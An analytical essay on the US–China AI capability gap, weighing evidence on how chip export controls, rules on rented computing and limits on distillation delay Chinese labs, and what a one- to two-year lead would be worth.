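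Government evaluators get results close to Epoch AI's. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire said a joint American and British assessment put Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

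The measured gap depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data. A follower eager to show it has caught up may do more of this tuning than the leader.

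The lag is also hard to date because a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can measure back to the American model that scored just above it or just below it, or fit smooth lines through both countries' results. Fitted lines have problems too. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to the length of task that models can complete and put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones in September. It also found open models improving fast enough to overtake closed ones in roughly a year. Mozilla promotes open models, and the trend may not have lasted, because American companies have since released much stronger models.

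All these measures use public releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they understate the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Four to seven months is therefore a fair estimate of the gap between released models, but the gap between the laboratories is probably longer.

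### Why the gap is not the delay

Net delay is how much further behind China is than it would have been without the restrictions, and nobody can observe how China would have done without them. Suppose that China is measured to be seven months behind. If it would have been two months behind with free access to American technology, the restrictions delayed it by five months. If it would have been nine months behind, they backfired. A narrowing gap, such as the UK institute found, doesn't mean that the restrictions backfired, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

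Companies can also lag when nobody denies them anything. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, a longer lag than Kimi's. Amazon may not have been trying for the highest score, but it was free to buy chips and hire American engineers.

The closest thing to a counterfactual is a calculation by the Institute for Progress, described in ChinaTalk. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on R1's answers, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

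According to a ChinaTalk article, Chinese laboratories benefit from following American companies in other ways besides distillation. They can buy training data and practice environments a few months after the American companies did, for a fraction of the price, and pick up techniques that others have already shown to work. The article estimates that without any of this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

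On this estimate, cutting off American answers, data and methods completely would delay China by about seven months. This is the best available figure, but it is rough. Any error in converting computing into months would change how many months are attributed to distillation and other borrowing. The estimate also leaves out the extra research that Chinese laboratories would do if they could no longer borrow, which would presumably recover some of the seven months. For the denial to backfire, they would have to recover all seven while running their experiments on far fewer chips.

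### The November rule as a test

The American rule on rented computing, in effect since 19 November 2026, could provide better evidence, because it threatens to remove a large share of Chinese laboratories' computing on a known date. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing than about 760 Nvidia H100s provide. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

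The rule has gaps. It does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed or shop. A broad reading of that exemption could exclude a lot of computing from the rule, because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is probably the main customer of the company that runs two of the largest sites in Malaysia.

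ChinaTalk's model measures how many months later China reaches a given amount of computing in large clusters. Each 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's headline would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half of rented computing. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be smaller than the gap in computing, because followers can learn from the leader.

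Chinese companies are already preparing for slower progress. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report published by The Business Times. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, so losing that access may hurt the company a lot.

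The lag added by a longer interval between releases depends on how much each new model improves on the last. If Moonshot's next models are each as far behind at launch as its current ones, moving from a six-month to a 12-month interval adds only three months to its average lag, because each model stays in use longer before the next one replaces it. If each release brings only as much improvement as before, Moonshot falls another six months behind with every release. The sources' forecast doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, and it assumes a complete cutoff that the rule may not achieve.

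Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that the company will train its models more slowly and release updates later, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. His statement is more convincing than an anonymous forecast because Tencent has little to gain from giving its investors bad news. Alibaba expects to train more of its Qwen models on processors from its own chip subsidiary, a clear case of the controls spurring domestic effort. Both companies are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Smaller laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.AI have less to fall back on, and they need regular releases to attract investment.

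### Rhodium's scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December by the research firm Rhodium Group, looks further ahead. It compares the total AI computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In one, Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly enforces the rules on rented computing power and smuggling and stops licensing sales of the H200 chip to China.

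| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 compute gap, from sixfold to twelvefold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and both countries use equally good methods, a sixfold gap puts China about nine months behind and a twelvefold gap about 13. Strict enforcement would therefore add nearly four months to China's lag in 2027. If effective compute only tripled each year, the same doubling would add between seven and eight months.

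The figures for 2030 also allow a check on the backfire argument. The assumption most favourable to critics of controls is that China's chip output would grow slowly if Washington kept selling and quickly under strict enforcement. China would then face a fivefold gap in 2030 under either policy, but strict enforcement would have left it with much less computing for several years before that. Any backfire would have to come after 2030. If Chinese output would have grown at the same rate under both policies, strict enforcement leaves China clearly worse off in 2030.

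These scenarios rest on uncertain estimates of chip production, and Rhodium thinks a muddled policy somewhere between the two is most likely. Strict enforcement would also be a large change. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the November rule at all.

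### What the test leaves open about know-how

Rhodium's scenarios count chips and leave out differences in efficiency. If American laboratories had secret methods that made them three times as efficient, a twelvefold gap in chips would become a 36-fold gap in effective compute. At tenfold annual growth, this would lengthen the lead from about 13 months to almost 19. If the methods reached China within weeks, the lead would stay close to 13 months. A shortage of chips does not determine whether the methods stay secret, although ChinaTalk raises the possibility that Chinese companies will try harder to steal them to make up for lost computing.

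American companies also strengthened their defences against distillation just before the rule took effect. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, people will be tempted to credit the rule alone for the combined effect of the rule and these defences.

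The timing of delays may help separate the effects of limits on distillation from those of limits on computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Voice of America, whose reporting Lin draws on, that limits on distillation should affect smaller updates first because these depend on post-training. A lack of rented computing should mainly affect the long pre-training runs behind new flagship models. Delays to minor updates early in 2027 would therefore suggest that losing access to American models' answers had hurt, while delays only to flagships would suggest that a lack of chips had.

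### Can the United States secure a lead of one to two years?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from both measures, but its claim can still be compared with other estimates.

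If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 12-month lead requires ten times the rival's effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires 100 times. Rhodium's twelvefold gap under strict enforcement would be enough for a 12-month lead if Chinese laboratories had equally good methods. A 24-month lead would also require American methods to be about eight times as efficient. Aschenbrenner thought secrecy could provide an advantage that large, but DeepSeek's quick rediscovery of the method for training reasoning models suggests it would be hard to keep. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if enforcement is strict, but the upper end also depends on American companies keeping secrets much better than they have so far.

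Anthropic's best example of the value of a lead is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and with its help the developers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the same weaknesses to break into American systems. Even a few months were valuable in this case because the defenders knew how to use the time.

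A lead could also give American companies time to slow down and test their models. Amodei argues that democracies can slow their own development only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian writes that the policy in practice seems to be that more is always better. That is a serious problem for the argument, because a lead does nothing for safety if nobody is ever willing to use it. A government with a seven-month lead could spend three months on extra testing and still be ahead.

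### The case for keeping China dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's move to its own chips and give up the chance to keep it dependent on American computing. Huang has a large commercial interest in the outcome. He regards self-improving AI as another step in ordinary development, so he sees less reason to make large sacrifices for a temporary lead.

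Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes similar benefits from leaving rented computing unregulated. The American government could see some of what Chinese companies were doing and could still threaten to cut off their access later, while American firms would keep their customers.

This leverage is real but hard to use. China may stop believing the United States if it never carries out its threat to cut off supply, but carrying out the threat uses up the leverage. The Chinese government can also weaken the leverage by discouraging its companies from buying American chips, as it has already done with the H200. The threat is even less effective for methods, because a supplier cannot take them back. Access to finished models is more like renting chips, because the owner can withdraw it at any time.

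### Adoption as a rival measure of success

Some people think it matters more who puts good models to use than who builds the best one, and Anthropic partly agrees. It treats intelligence as the most important front of competition, but warns that China could make up for slightly weaker AI by bringing it into its economy and security services faster.

If American industry needed five years to reorganise around a new capability, and Chinese industry got the capability seven months later but needed only four years, China would finish five months earlier. Denial that added four months to China's lag would reduce that lead to one month, but an American programme that took a year off adoption at home would gain three times as much time.

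The available figures don't show that China is winning on adoption. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight ones, according to Mozilla. But closed models earned 96% of OpenRouter's model revenue between May and September 2025. The periods differ, and many large companies buy AI directly rather than through OpenRouter. Qian adds that people often treat Chinese government plans for adoption as achievements.

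The value of a few months therefore depends heavily on what the AI is used for. A few months can be decisive for finding and fixing weaknesses in software, where the side with the better model can act within days, but they matter much less for changing how factories and hospitals work.

### AI that does AI research

AI now does part of the research behind new models. Under full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium thinks this is not yet possible but may be getting close. Self-improvement could lengthen the leader's advantage, because better models produce better methods, which produce better models. But rivals could also use their own AI to help rediscover what the leader withholds, so secrets might not last as long.

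A simple calculation shows how both can happen at once. Let a be the leader's research speed and f the follower's, each as a multiple of today's. A method that the follower would need 24 months to rediscover today will take

24 / f months

and during that time the leader makes as much progress as it would in 24 × a / f months at today's pace. If AI doubles both sides' speed, the secret lasts 12 months instead of 24, but the leader still gains the equivalent of 24 months of today's progress. If the leader becomes four times as fast and the follower only twice as fast, the secret again lasts 12 months, but the leader gains the equivalent of 48. What counts for the lead in capability is whether a rises faster than f.

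Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing "compounds into algorithmic advantage", because finding better methods takes experiments and experiments take computing. Leading companies can also use their best models for research before anyone outside has access to them, when rivals cannot yet distil them. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said in a personal capacity that much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to consist of using computing more efficiently (reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If that is right, AI research is producing the kind of know-how that a company could withhold.

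A Chinese laboratory whose AI assistants are only a few months behind might still do research almost as fast, as long as it had the chips. AI research is mostly software work, and coding is where Chinese models seem to have learned most from American ones, according to ChinaTalk. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect this skill, because the code it writes and the actions it takes remain visible.

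Even before AI did much of the research, withheld methods did not stay exclusive for very long. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. AI assistants would make such work faster.

Faster progress also shortens the lead that a given chip advantage provides. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, a constant twelvefold gap would amount to a lead of between six and seven months, not 13, and a 12-month lead would require a hundredfold gap. So if progress accelerates as rapidly as Anthropic forecasts, each month of lead would be more valuable, but a lead of 12 to 24 months would be harder to achieve unless China had too little computing power to accelerate as well. Chip controls make such a shortage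 more likely. Methods would probably stay secret for less time than they do now, and secrecy would have to protect a constant stream of new methods instead of a few old ones.

### Costs to the country that withholds

Denial also harms the companies that lose customers. In a 2024 staff report, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that export controls had reduced the stock-market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion. The suppliers' profits and employment also fell, as did bank lending to them.

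The Center for Strategic and International Studies found no clear sign of harm to innovation at the 30 companies it examined. This is compatible with companies losing sales in China, since they can still protect their research budgets. But the finding has the same weakness as measurements of China's lag, because nobody knows how much the companies would have spent on research without the controls. The AI boom brought chip companies a great deal of money from other customers, which could easily hide a moderate loss.

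Losing Chinese sales costs suppliers less when they can find other buyers. Asian data centres have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and 24 November. If the rule contributed to that fall, data-centre owners lost income while other AI developers got cheaper computing. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, warns that in the longer run foreign suppliers may take over business that American companies have to refuse.

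These figures don't measure the harm from withholding methods. A company that keeps a training technique secret loses no sales in China and may gain some. But other American researchers cannot build on the technique and may spend months rediscovering it. Wartime secrecy orders on American patents had this effect on engineers at neighbouring companies, but nobody has measured it for AI.
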